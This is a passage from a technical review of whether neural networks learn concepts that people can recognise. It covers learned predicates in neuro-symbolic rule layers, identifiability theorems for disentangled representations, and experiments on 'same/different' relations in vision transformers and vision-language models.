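No predicate of this form can mean "X has the same colour as Y", whether the network encodes colours as 1, 2 and 3 or in any other way. For objects that differ only in colour and position, the sum inside the tanh would have to be positive for red with red and green with green, and negative for red with green and green with red. Adding the two positive sums gives s(red) + s(green) + t(red) + t(green) + 2b. Adding the two negative sums gives the same total, which cannot be both positive and negative. The same argument applies to shape. "Between"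 depends on whether two objects match, which no single predicate in the extracted rule could have expressed, however training had gone.

Several predicates together can express a single human concept. The rule requires predicate 9 to be false of both (Y, Z) and (Z, Y). If this predicate ranks objects on some scale, the two conditions together test for sameness, as they did with the colour codes. This reading of predicate 9 is a guess, since the plots for this rule cover only predicate 6. If it is right, the human concept corresponds to a pair of conditions, and a search through single predicates would not find it.

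The experiment therefore supports the claim that a network can reason accurately with a predicate whose meaning people can't recognise, but it doesn't establish how common such predicates are. That would require doing many runs, examining more of the predicates in each, and using a better test than visual inspection to judge whether they match human concepts.

### Later systems with the same layer

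The contrast between given and learned predicates recurs in later work on the semi-symbolic layer. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) examined whether the layer could learn from real-world data with many classes or several labels per example. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) adapted it to agents that learn by trial and error. One agent walks along a corridor where "left" and "right" swap their effects at a certain place. It receives its location as an input, and its extracted policy is to go left in state 1 and right everywhere else. This policy is readable because the designers supplied the predicate "in state 1".

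*Neural Disjunctive Normal Forms for Learning Exact Rank Filters* (2026) also starts from given true-or-false values, and shows that settings between "and" and "or" can have an exact meaning too. With five inputs of weight 1 and δ = ½, the bias is ½ × (1 − 5) = −2, so the total is positive only if at least four of the inputs are true. The interpretation is exact because the inputs already have fixed values.

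In another experiment by Baugh and colleagues, the agent had to learn its predicates. It saw a 3 × 3 grid of cells in front of it and had to pass through three doors. An encoder turned this view into numbered predicates such as a_3, and rules used them to choose an action. Of 32 runs, 26 solved the task, and 25 of those produced a logic program that finished in the fewest possible steps. To interpret the predicates, Baugh and colleagues then searched for the smallest set of raw observations that would define each one. They call the result "a possible set of definitions", so there may be others.

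Baugh and colleagues could still edit such a program by hand. When they changed the task so that the agent had to toggle the goal instead of walking into it, they rewrote the rules, and the agent succeeded without further training. Learned predicates can therefore be useful to people who work out their meaning later, at least when the input is as simple as a few grid cells. Baugh and colleagues also prove that their translation between network and program is correct in both directions, but that translation does not extend to the learned predicates.

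Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, describe the neural predicates of both pix2rule and Neural DNF-MT as "not inherently interpretable" and add that the search for definitions may not find a solution. Their "disentangling" applies to rules, not concepts. For example, an "and" unit with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6 and a bias of −12 is true when inputs 1 and 5 are false and at least two of three further conditions hold: input 2 is false, input 3 is false, input 4 is true. Replacing every weight with 6 or −6 would make all five conditions compulsory, whereas splitting the unit into three rules, one for each pair of the further conditions, preserves its behaviour exactly.

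This makes extraction much more reliable. On a dataset of mushrooms, the old method lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by 0.316, and the new one by 0.029. The extracted rules are also readable when the inputs are given. In four datasets on gene networks, each input represents whether a gene is active, and the rules predict which genes will be active next, with F1 scores of at least 0.987.

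But a more faithful rule does not make its predicates any clearer. For a dataset on forest cover, Baugh, Perreault and colleagues used an ordinary neural network to produce the predicates. The resulting program contains conditions such as "not a_6, a_27, not a_57", with no explanation of what these stand for. This was also the only one of ten datasets where the new extraction method lost more accuracy than the old one (0.043 against 0.036). The researchers suggest this may be because their faithfulness guarantee does not hold for learned predicates.

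Their remedy is to restrict the form of a predicate to "feature > threshold":

p = tanh((x − t) / T)

Here x is one input feature, t is a learned threshold, and T is a number that shrinks during training so that p moves towards 1 or −1. Such a predicate is readable because people chose its form and the feature already has a meaning, but it can still be uninformative. In a program that predicts breast cancer from measurements such as age, glucose and body mass index, one learned predicate is "feature_0 > −269.8". None of these measurements can be negative, so unless the inputs were rescaled, the predicate is true of every patient. The method also depends on features that mean something individually. Applied to an image, it could produce "pixel 40 is brighter than 0.3", which is clear but doesn't identify the shape the pixel belongs to.

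## Whether training determines what a predicate means

Cingillioglu and Russo blamed their unreadable predicate on training that did not reward disentanglement. A training label can leave the meaning of a predicate open, as an example with four kinds of object shows. Each object has a colour bit c (0 for red, 1 for blue) and a shape bit s (0 for a square, 1 for an L-shape), and all four combinations are equally common. A network sees pairs of objects, and the label is "true" if the two have the same colour and shape.

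The obvious solution is to learn two predicates, "same c" and "same s", and join them with "and". But the network could replace c with the bit

u = c XOR s

which is 1 if exactly one of c and s is 1:

| Object | c | s | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| red square | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red L-shape | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| blue square | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| blue L-shape | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each combination of u and s belongs to only one kind of object, so two objects with the same u and the same s also have the same colour. The rule "same u and same s" therefore labels every pair correctly, and it is as short as "same c and same s". Yet "same u" doesn't mean "same colour". The two predicates agree only when the shapes match, which happens in 8 of the 16 ordered pairs, so their agreement is no better than chance. A third rule, "same c and same u", also labels every pair correctly, and it has no predicate for shape.

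Balancing the dataset, as the Relations Game does, doesn't help, because replacing c with u swaps two of the balanced groups of pairs. A pair that differs only in shape now differs in both u and s, and a pair that differs in both colour and shape differs only in s. Writing the rule in advance doesn't help either, because "same first predicate and same second predicate" fits all three solutions.

### What breaks the tie

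Suppose the training data also include a separate label for "same colour", and the network must compute this label from a single predicate. "Same c" gives the correct label for every pair, while "same u" and "same s" are each wrong for half of the pairs. This depends on the restriction to a single predicate, because two colours match exactly when "same u" and "same s" are both true or both false. If its later layers can combine predicates freely, a network with u and s but no colour predicate can learn both labels perfectly.

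Unequal frequencies can also rule out some alternatives. Suppose 90% of objects are blue, and half of the objects of each colour are squares. Colour and shape are then independent, but u and s are not, because u is 1 for 90% of squares and only 10% of L-shapes. A training method that favours independent predicates would therefore reject the pair (u, s). It would still accept (c, u), because u is 1 for half of the red objects and half of the blue ones. The network would then learn colour, but it might learn u instead of shape.

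Yeredor (2010), in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields*, proved the general rule that one can recover several independent bits mixed by XOR from the joint frequencies of the mixtures if and only if none of the bits is split 50/50. One way is to find the combinations with the lowest entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 1 for a fair coin. If 90% of objects are blue and 80% are L-shapes, the entropy is 0.47 for c, 0.72 for s and 0.83 for u, so this method picks colour and shape.

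How often each object appears matters only if training rewards independence or something similar. Training on the label "same object" does not, because all three rules fit that label perfectly however common each object is.

A real network might still learn c because it is easier to compute. The network can read an object's colour from a single pixel, whereas u also depends on the whole shape. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias. It comes from the network or its training and favours one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

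### The impossibility theorem

In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped to obtain disentangled representations without any labels, by training networks to describe images with independent numbers. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence alone can't achieve this. Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors that vary continuously, such as hue and size. For any such factors, there are infinitely many invertible functions f that turn them into new factors with two properties:

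- The new factors have exactly the same joint distribution as the old ones, so they are also independent.
- Almost everywhere, each new factor depends on every old one (in symbols, ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, where z_j is an old factor).

The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its rank, the fraction of cases with a lower value. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
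2. Replace each rank by the number that has this rank in a standard normal distribution (the Gaussian bell curve).
3. Rotate the resulting list of numbers, using a rotation that mixes all of them. For two numbers a and b, a rotation by 45° gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

The rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of independent standard normal numbers, because that distribution is the same in every direction. But it mixes the original factors, so changing only an object's size can change both new factors. For example, suppose an object's hue has rank 0.84 and its size has rank 0.50. Step 2 turns these into about 1 and 0, the rotation gives 0.71 and 0.71, and converting back to ranks gives 0.76 and 0.76. If the size rank rises to 0.84 and the hue stays the same, the new factors become 0.50 and 0.92.

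Any collection of images that comes from hue and size could also have come, with the same frequencies, from two factors that each mix hue with size. A method that learns only from the images must give the same representation in both cases, and that representation can't be disentangled with respect to both sets of factors.

The theorem requires continuous distributions, so it doesn't apply to the colour and shape bits, where unequal frequencies could determine what a predicate means. The distribution of a continuous factor can't determine this, because steps 1 and 2 can transform any such distribution into a normal one.

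The theorem does not rule out disentanglement in practice. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues point out that it ignores any structure in real data, and that some models may naturally converge to the true factors. The theorem does establish that success requires an inductive bias in the model and data that suit that bias. It covers only learning without labels, so it does not show how much labels could help.

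### An experiment with 12,000 networks

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods had a suitable bias. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which are autoencoders whose code is a short list of noisy numbers. To get this many, they combined six training objectives meant to encourage disentanglement with six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. Every network had the same architecture and ten numbers in its code. They scored the networks on six measures of disentanglement.

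The choice of objective explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, runs with poor settings often scored higher than runs with good settings.

This matters more because Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without ground-truth labels. Quantities such as the reconstruction error showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. They also took the settings that had scored best in one test and used them in another. The resulting network did at least as well as a randomly chosen one 80.7% of the time when the dataset and the measure stayed the same, 59.3% when only the dataset changed, and 54.9%, barely better than chance, when both changed.

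Training mostly achieved what the objectives directly rewarded. As the penalty grew, numbers sampled from the noisy code became less correlated. But researchers normally represent each image by its average code, and with most objectives, the numbers in these averages became more correlated.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) extended the study to over 14,000 networks and eight datasets, and found that different measures of disentanglement don't always give consistent results. Both studies cover methods from 2018 or earlier, with penalty strengths that Locatello and colleagues fixed in advance. Other settings might have done better, but the theorem doesn't depend on which methods and settings were tested.

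### What a guarantee can leave open

Much of the later theory concerns extra assumptions that make the factors identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions determine them up to certain stated changes. The guarantee is stronger when fewer changes are allowed. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes two standards. Under the stricter one, each learned number corresponds to one true factor, although the order may differ and each number may be an invertible function of its factor. Under the weaker one, only blocks of numbers correspond to blocks of factors, and the factors within a block may be mixed. Other guarantees hold only up to a linear map, so each learned number may be a weighted sum of all the factors.

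The difference matters considerably for predicates. An invertible change to the colour factor alone preserves "same colour", because two objects have equal colours exactly when their changed values are equal. A continuous invertible change to brightness either preserves "brighter than" or reverses it, because such a function of one number either always rises or always falls. But if colour and shape share a block, the data may fix only the predicate "same colour and same shape". Under a linear map, two objects can have equal values on one learned number without matching in colour or shape, as with the scale that added colour and shape codes.

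### Classification training

Ordinary classification can recover factors up to a linear map. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved this under the following assumptions:

- The factors of each image form a list z of fixed length, so that z is a point on a sphere.
- Each class has a central point v on the sphere, and its images cluster around that point in a bell-shaped distribution. There are enough classes, spread out widely enough.
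- Different factors always produce different images.
- Training finds the best possible network, whose last layer is linear.

Under these assumptions, the logarithm of the true odds between classes A and B is a weighted sum of the factors, κ⟨v_A − v_B, z⟩, where κ measures how tightly the classes cluster. The network computes its log-odds as a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation. If its predictions are perfect, the two sums must be equal for every image. Each additional class adds another such equation, and with enough classes the representation must be a linear function of the factors.

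To test this on images, Reizinger and colleagues trained networks to predict an object's category, then measured how well they could predict other factors from the representation. The correlations between predicted and true values include these:

| Dataset and factor | Raw pixels | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
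| dSprites, scale | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 3D Shapes, object size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 3D Shapes, viewing angle | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| MPI 3D (real images), horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Cars 3D, elevation | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Training clearly made several factors easier to decode than they were from the pixels, but it is doubtful that the theorem explains this. dSprites has only three shapes, which give two independent equations, too few to determine scale and both coordinates of position. The shape label also carries no information about position, since every shape appears in every position. The network may have retained position because nothing in training removed it. Testing an untrained network could have checked this explanation, but the comparison did not include one. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from an untrained network.

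Reizinger and colleagues included untrained networks in a test on photographs from ImageNet-X, where people had marked properties of each image. Linear classifiers predicted most of these properties from two trained networks significantly better than chance. They could also predict some of them, such as whether the image was darker or brighter than usual, from untrained networks or from the pixels.

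Even if the theorem's assumptions hold and the representation is linear in the factors, the factors are only decodable from it, and classification gives the network no reason to separate them further. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) states the general result that if two representations differ by an invertible linear map, the best linear classifier makes the same predictions from either. For example, suppose a class score is 3 times the colour code. A network that stores the colour code plus the shape code, and the colour code minus the shape code, can compute the same score by adding the two stored values and multiplying by 1.5.

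Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, add a condition on the size of the representation. The labels depend on a certain number of independent combinations of factors. If the representation has at least that many numbers, the part that affects the classification is linear in the factors. With fewer numbers, the best solution is generally nonlinear. In simulations whose labels depended on eight dimensions, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one when the representation had two, four or six numbers, and the two did equally well with eight or ten. The theorem does not constrain anything that has no effect on the labels.

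### From mixtures to single factors

*DSReg* (2026) explains why it is hard to recover individual factors from a linear mixture. If the factors are normally distributed, rotating them doesn't change their distribution, so a training objective that depends only on this distribution can't distinguish the original factors from rotated ones. Telling them apart requires something else that changes under rotation, and *DSReg* uses the structure of the dependencies between variables.

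Zhou and Klindt avoid the problem by assuming that the factors instead follow an exponential distribution within each class, so they are never negative and are usually small. The network's units can't be negative either, which excludes many rotations. For example, a 45° rotation would turn the factors (0, 1) into (−0.71, 0.71), which contains a negative number.

Mixtures with positive weights are still possible, so Zhou and Klindt penalise high activity while holding the units' variance fixed. Suppose two independent factors each have a mean and a variance of 1. A unit that represents one of them has an average squared activity of 1 + 1² = 2. A unit that computes 0.71 times their sum also has a variance of 1, but its mean is 1.41, so its average squared activity is 1 + 1.41² = 3. The penalty is therefore higher for mixing, and lowest when each factor has its own unit. If there are exactly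 as many units as factors, this recovers the factors up to their order and a positive scale.

In simulations, the units came to represent single factors only when the factors were non-negative and sparse and the units couldn't be negative. Letting the factors take negative values made the result much worse, but moderate violations of several other assumptions did little harm.

Zhou and Klindt also looked for signs of the effect in real networks, where the true factors are unknown. They reasoned that if units recover real factors, the most interpretable units should have counterparts in other networks. In all twelve comparisons across four image-recognition networks, units with higher interpretability scores tended to have closer matches. The corresponding correlations between neurons in two macaques were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. Matching units show that two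 networks have learned something in common, but it need not be a concept that people would name.

Zhou and Klindt also consider cases with more factors than the labels can distinguish directly. If only a few factors are active in any one image, and the classifier can tell apart any two such combinations, one can in principle recover all the factors from the mixture. In simulations with one active factor at a time, an unsupervised method recovered the factors with a mean correlation of about 0.86. The correlation fell notably as more factors became active at once.

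### Several tasks that depend on different factors

In the example with colour and shape bits, a "same colour" label broke the tie when the network had to read that label from one predicate. Lachapelle and colleagues prove a more general version for numerical factors. In their setup, many tasks share one encoder, and each task has its own linear layer, or reader, that produces its answer. Each task depends on only some of the factors, and its reader may use at most as many numbers from the representation as the task has relevant factors.

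This restriction rules out mixtures. A task about colour alone needs two numbers if the network stores the sum and difference of the colour and shape codes, but only one if it stores colour separately. Under the theorem's assumptions, any representation that fits all the tasks with such sparse readers is disentangled, up to the order and scale of the factors. The result also holds when the factors aren't independent, for example when most large objects are blue.

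For every factor, there must be tasks that don't use it but together use all the others. With colour, shape and size, three tasks can satisfy this condition: one that depends on colour and shape, one on shape and size, and one on colour and size. The factors' weights must also vary between tasks. If every task used colour and shape in the same proportion, the network could store their weighted sum as a single number. The full theorem assumes infinitely many tasks.

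This condition, applied loosely to the Relations Game, suggests why training on more tasks need not produce a colour predicate. None of the four true-or-false tasks depends on colour without shape, so a network can train on all of them, as one version of pix2rule did, without needing to separate the two. Only the "colour/shape" task requires separating them. The theorem assumes linear readers and tasks about single inputs rather than relations, so it doesn't cover pix2rule directly.

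Lachapelle and colleagues tested their method on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images. For each task, they calculated the answers as a weighted sum of a few true factors plus noise. Training then alternated between two steps:

1. Fit a linear reader for each task, with a penalty for every number it uses.
2. Adjust the shared encoder to reduce the error of these readers.

With a suitable penalty, the learned numbers correlated closely with the true factors, even when the factors were strongly correlated with one another. A competing method that relied on the factors being independent did much worse when they were correlated. But the penalty had to be neither too weak nor too strong, and Lachapelle and colleagues note that one can't tell from accuracy on new data which setting disentangles best. The tasks also came from the same factors the method was supposed to find, so the experiment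 confirms the theorem on images but doesn't show that naturally occurring tasks have the required variety.

They also applied sparse readers to *mini*ImageNet, a set of photographs for testing how well networks learn new classes from a few examples. The readers could ignore around 30% of the features with no loss of accuracy. This dataset has no labelled factors, so we cannot tell from this result whether the remaining features match concepts.

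In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis and Bhargava (2024) prove a related result. An optimal system that gathers evidence over time to answer several classification questions must implicitly contain coordinates for the underlying factors. In recurrent networks trained this way, the factors lay along roughly perpendicular directions, and the networks could predict them in situations outside the training data. As with the rotated network of Geiger and colleagues, a direction may combine several units, so a predicate that reads a single unit could still mix concepts.

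### Auxiliary variables, pairs and interventions

Other guarantees use information about how the data arose. One option is an auxiliary variable, such as the time each picture was taken. Suppose colour and shape are independent at any given time, but the proportions of blue objects and of L-shapes both change during the day. When neither proportion is 50%, u is no longer independent of either shape or colour, so we can tell that u is the wrong predicate.

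Reizinger and colleagues describe the general version of this method, which Hyvärinen and colleagues introduced in 2019. A network learns to distinguish images paired with their real auxiliary variable from images paired with a random one. If the factors are independent given the auxiliary variable, and their distributions vary enough with it, the network recovers each factor up to a separate invertible change. For some simple families of distributions, it is guaranteed to recover the factors only up to a linear map. Reizinger and colleagues treat a class label as one kind of auxiliary variable, so their tests on dSprites and 3D Shapes also illustrate this approach, including the weaker recovery up to a linear map.

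Pairs of observations offer another clue if few factors change between them, as in neighbouring frames of a video. If only an object's shape changes, one bit changes in terms of c and s, but both change in terms of u and s. Training that rewards representations in which few entries change would therefore favour c and s over u and s. Ruling out c and u takes pairs in which only the colour changes, because a change in shape alters u but not c. A video in which colour and shape always changed together would offer no such clue. Zhou and Klindt point out that methods based on how factors persist over time have given stronger guarantees than most, identifying each factor up to reordering.

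An experimenter can also intervene on the factors. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) summarises how well the factors can then be recovered, mainly when the observations are linear mixtures of them. A soft intervention changes how a factor behaves but leaves it under the influence of its causes. With soft interventions on every factor, each can be recovered, though possibly mixed with its direct causes. For example, if the time of day affects whether a car's headlights are on, the learned headlight variable may also contain the time of day. A hard intervention cuts a factor off from its causes, as when an experimenter switches the headlights on regardless of the time. With one hard intervention on each factor, and linear causal relations between them, the factors can be recovered exactly, except for their order and scale.

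Soft interventions might be enough for factors that don't influence one another, such as colour and shape in the Relations Game, because these factors have no causes among the other factors to mix with. But these particular guarantees don't carry over to images, because pixels are not linear mixtures of colour and shape. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* summarises some results that allow general causal relations between the factors and recover each factor up to a function that always increases or always decreases.

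A weaker aim is to identify only what two sources of information share. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) develops this idea using set operations. Suppose one group of measurements depends on colour and shape, and another on shape and size. Under fairly mild assumptions, one can separate shape, which affects both groups, from colour and size, which each affect only one. With stronger assumptions about which measurements depend on which factors, one can recover each factor individually.

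### Decoders that draw objects separately

The remaining approach restricts how factors produce an image. Object-centred networks represent an image as "slots", lists of numbers each meant to describe one object. *Meta-probabilistic Modeling* (2026) describes a common design called an additive decoder. The network draws every slot separately with the same decoder, computes a mask that determines how much each slot contributes to each pixel, and adds up the results.

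Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, provide a theory that fits this design. They distinguish factors by how they act on observed variables such as pixels, and assume nothing about how often each value occurs. They give several criteria for when factors act independently, and prove that under any of these one can identify blocks of factors, even if the factors are statistically dependent.

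Two objects that don't overlap affect different pixels, so if a slot mixed them, changing that slot would change pixels in both places. But an object's colour and shape affect many of the same pixels, so separating slots by the pixels they affect can give each object its own slot without giving colour and shape separate numbers within it. For relational predicates, this would determine what X and Y refer to, but not which of their properties a predicate compares.

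The design doesn't guarantee correct slots in practice either. *Meta-probabilistic Modeling* reports how well its model's slots matched the objects in images, using a standard score for comparing two groupings. The score fell sharply as regularisation increased.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proposes a condition that could also separate properties of the same object. A slight change in one factor changes each pixel by some amount, and these amounts form a list. The condition is that the lists for different factors are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their matching entries sum to zero. The paper argues that this makes the factors recoverable without labels, up to the usual ambiguities, even if they are statistically dependent.

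Orthogonality isn't always sufficient. If the two lists are A and B, rotating the factors by 45° gives two new lists whose dot product is (|B|² − |A|²)/2, where |A| and |B| are the lengths of A and B. This is zero if the lengths are equal. If they are equal everywhere and the factors are normally distributed, the rotated factors satisfy the condition as well as the original ones, so a guarantee has to exclude this case.

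The condition also excludes some familiar concepts. Size and brightness, the two concepts in Campbell and Cohen's experiment, would fail to meet it on images of a bright object with soft edges on a black background. Enlarging the object makes its edges brighter all round, as does increasing its brightness, so the products of the two changes at each pixel add up. Position and brightness are orthogonal on such images, because moving the object slightly makes the pixels on one side brighter and those on the other side darker, so the products with a change in brightness cancel out.

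## The case that matching concepts emerge in large pretrained networks

None of these guarantees covers a network that was first trained (pretrained) on hundreds of millions of varied photographs. Such a network may still separate colour from shape, because a part that tracks colour alone is useful for many images.

The main evidence comes from Lepori and colleagues, who fine-tuned (further trained) pretrained vision transformers to judge whether two objects are the same. A single label covers shape and colour together, so a network that separates the two does more than the labels require, as the XOR example showed.

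### Judging "same" and "different"

Each image contains two objects on a white background. The 16 shapes and 16 colours give 256 different objects, and the correct answer is "same" only if both shape and colour match. Half of the 6,400 training images were "same". The pixels of an object vary slightly around its colour, in a new way in every image, so a network can't succeed by comparing one pixel from each object.

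In a harder task, called relational match-to-sample, the network sees two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "same" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The network has to judge each pair and then compare the two judgements, as with the four-item sequences of Geiger and colleagues.

The networks had nearly identical designs but different pretraining. CLIP had learned to match images with captions. DINOv2 and its predecessor DINO had learned, without labels or captions, to give consistent outputs for altered versions of an image. A masked autoencoder (MAE) had learned to fill in missing patches. Another network had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and the last started from random weights. Their test accuracies, in per cent, were:

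| Pretraining | Images (millions) | Two objects | Two objects, realistic scenes | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3 | 93.9 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5 | 48.0 | 98.2 |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | 97.5 | 53.0 | 89.3 |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6 | 50.9 | 87.7 |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0 | 52.4 | 93.4 |
| None | – | 80.5 | 49.9 | 50.1 |

Guessing would score 50% in every column. The realistic scenes are computer-generated pictures of three-dimensional objects on a table, and the networks had no extra training on them.

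### Objects first, comparisons later

A vision transformer moves information between patches through its attention heads. Lepori and colleagues measured whether each head attended within objects or between them. For 1,000 images with two objects each, they calculated the share of attention from each object's patches that went to patches outside that object. A head's score is the larger of the two shares, averaged over the images. A head that scores near 0 attends within single objects, and one that scores near 1 attends elsewhere in the image.

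In the CLIP network, which has twelve layers numbered from 0, most attention heads in the first half attended within objects, and most in the second half attended beyond them. With two objects, attention within objects peaked in layer 3 and attention between them peaked in layer 6. With two pairs of objects, attention within pairs peaked in layer 5 and attention between pairs peaked later. Lepori and colleagues call the first half a perceptual stage and the second a relational stage, an order that the network's design does not impose.

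DINOv2 also had the two stages, and the ImageNet network had them loosely. In DINO and MAE, the two kinds of attention were mixed throughout, and the network trained from scratch on two objects had almost no heads that attended within objects. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining data matters more than the training method, but the six networks differ in both, so comparing them can't confirm this.

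A network can be highly accurate without the stages, since MAE reached 98% on two objects without them. The stages also don't ensure that a network will work on new kinds of image. DINOv2 processed the realistic scenes in two stages as well, but its answers were no more accurate than guesses.

### Copying a colour from one object to another

To find out what the perceptual stage produces, Lepori and colleagues used interchange interventions. Here is how they tested for colour at a given layer:

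1. Choose a base image whose two objects differ only in colour, such as an orange cross and a brown cross. The correct answer is "different".
2. Choose a source image that contains a brown object and whose correct answer is also "different".
3. Run the network on the source image and record the part of the brown object's representation that supposedly carries colour.
4. Run the network on the base image, and overwrite the same part of the orange cross's representation with the recorded values.
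5. See whether the answer changes to "same".

The answer should change only if the later layers receive two brown crosses. Copying the source image's answer would not change it, because that answer is also "different". Copying a different shape along with the colour would not change it either, since the objects would then differ in shape. Other trials made matching objects different, and a parallel set copied shape instead of colour.

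The researchers had to search for the part of the layer's activity that carries colour. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activity and a choice of rotated coordinates to copy, adjusting both until the swaps produce the intended answers. They then tested the result on new images. Some researchers object that such a search can be flexible enough to create the effect it reports. As a control, Lepori and colleagues copied from the wrong object in the source image, and the success rate did not rise above chance. They also shuffled the four patches covering each object during the search, so the part they found had to describe the object as a whole.

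In the CLIP network, swaps of shape and swaps of colour both succeeded in the early layers, on both tasks. From layer 5 onwards, the success rate was at chance or below. It can fall below 50% because a swap that has no effect counts as a failure. With two pairs of objects it stayed around 50% in deeper layers, possibly because copying the overall answer instead of the colour gives the right result in about half of those trials. The drop fits the attention patterns, because once the network has compared the objects, it is too late for a change in one object's colour to affect the comparison.

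CLIP therefore represents shape and colour separately in its early layers and makes causal use of them, which is more than the plots of PrediNet's axes could show. DINOv2 gave similar results, while the other networks separated the two properties less well. CLIP's training captions often name colours and objects, so people had supplied some of these concepts indirectly. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so it is the better example of concepts emerging without people supplying them.

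### How general is the learned relation?

PrediNet's subtraction gives zero for any two identical lists of numbers. Lepori and colleagues tested whether the comparison in a vision transformer is equally general. They overwrote the colour (or shape) part of both objects with an artificial list of numbers, using the same list twice to make the objects match and two different lists to make them differ. They made these lists in four ways:

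- adding the lists of two real objects, which worked best;
- averaging the lists of two real objects, which worked somewhat less well;
- drawing each number separately from the values it takes across real objects, which had limited success;
- drawing each number from a standard normal distribution, which failed completely.

The network had not just memorised particular colours, because the sums and averages do not correspond to any object it had seen. But its predicate "X has the same colour as Y" holds only for lists of numbers that resemble real colours. Drawing each number separately gives it a typical value but ignores how the numbers vary together, which may be why this method did so much worse than adding.

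Lepori and colleagues used the task with two pairs to test directly whether the network represents "same" itself. They trained a linear probe to tell from a pair's tokens whether its objects matched, which gave one direction for "same" and another for "different". Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair should make the network treat the pair as mismatched and reverse its final answer. In the CLIP network this worked reliably at layer 5, while adding the direction that already applied to the pair had little effect.

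This is good evidence for a relational predicate that matches a human concept, since one direction works for pairs of any colour and shape. After layer 5, the probe could still decode the judgement accurately, but intervening on it soon stopped changing the network's answer. The intervention also worked very well in DINOv2. It worked much less well in DINO, MAE and the ImageNet network, even though these solved between 88% and 93% of the test images. These three networks apparently reach their answers without one representation of "same" that applies whatever the objects look like.

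### New combinations of shape and colour

Separate representations of shape and colour should help a network judge combinations it has never seen. To test this, Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 32 of the 256 objects, pairing each shape with two colours. CLIP scored 98.5% on two-object images with unseen combinations, while a network trained from scratch scored 76%. Among the networks they compared, those with more successful swaps also did better on familiar objects, new combinations, and new shapes and colours.

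That comparison covers only four networks, and the more disentangled ones had also seen more images, which could explain their accuracy instead. Changing the training of a single network is a better test. Lepori and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the 32 objects while requiring it to encode shape in one half of a layer's numbers and colour in the other. Accuracy on new combinations rose from 75.9% to 86.1%. In another experiment, they rewarded the network for attending first within objects and then between them, without labelling shape or colour. This raised accuracy on new combinations to 92.3%, so separating the two concepts helps but isn't the only way to improve accuracy.

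With two pairs of objects, neither measure was enough alone. The network scored 49.4% when it was required to encode shape and colour, and 50.1% with the rewards for attention. With both, it scored 91.4%, and 77.4% on new combinations. A network can evidently have the right object-level concepts and still fail to learn the relation between them.

### Relations in current vision-language models

Researchers have since looked for relational concepts in general-purpose models that handle images and text. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two sample pictures labelled with a nonsense word, such as "XXX", and asked which of two further pictures was also an "XXX". The samples share a pattern of colours and sizes, for instance small-large-small. One candidate has the same pattern but new objects, and the other has the samples' objects in a different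 pattern. Either choice is valid, and it shows whether the model associates the word with the relation or with the objects.

When they had to answer directly, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the matching relation, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 43% of trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 32%. Asking the smaller models to reason step by step raised these figures to 100% and 83%. In the Gemma-4 family of open models, the rate rose from 26% for the smallest model to 100% for the largest. Children also shift from matching objects to matching relations as they grow older.

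The relation was less robust in smaller models. Minegishi and colleagues varied the exact colours and sizes of the objects without changing whether each was red or blue, small or large. In the most extreme condition, the rate for one of the smaller Gemma-4 models fell from about 75% to about 50%, while the rate for a larger one fell by only about 8 points.

Minegishi and colleagues also examined the internal representations of the open models. The samples' representations were more like that of the picture with the same objects in the early layers, and more like that of the picture with the same pattern in the late layers. When the researchers replaced the activity of individual attention heads, one head in each model had the largest effect in favour of the relation, and another in favour of the objects. Disabling the relational heads also harmed performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract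 grid puzzles, more than disabling random heads did. When the models reasoned step by step, however, they reached the relational answer without relying on these heads.

This extends the evidence beyond models fine-tuned to judge "same" and "different". But the matching pictures share both a pattern of colours and a pattern of sizes, and comparing whole pictures does not show whether a head represents the two separately. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* describes vectors that can change how a model handles an individual relation, and reports that the vectors also help solve analogies involving relations they were not trained on.

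### Patches of the same object

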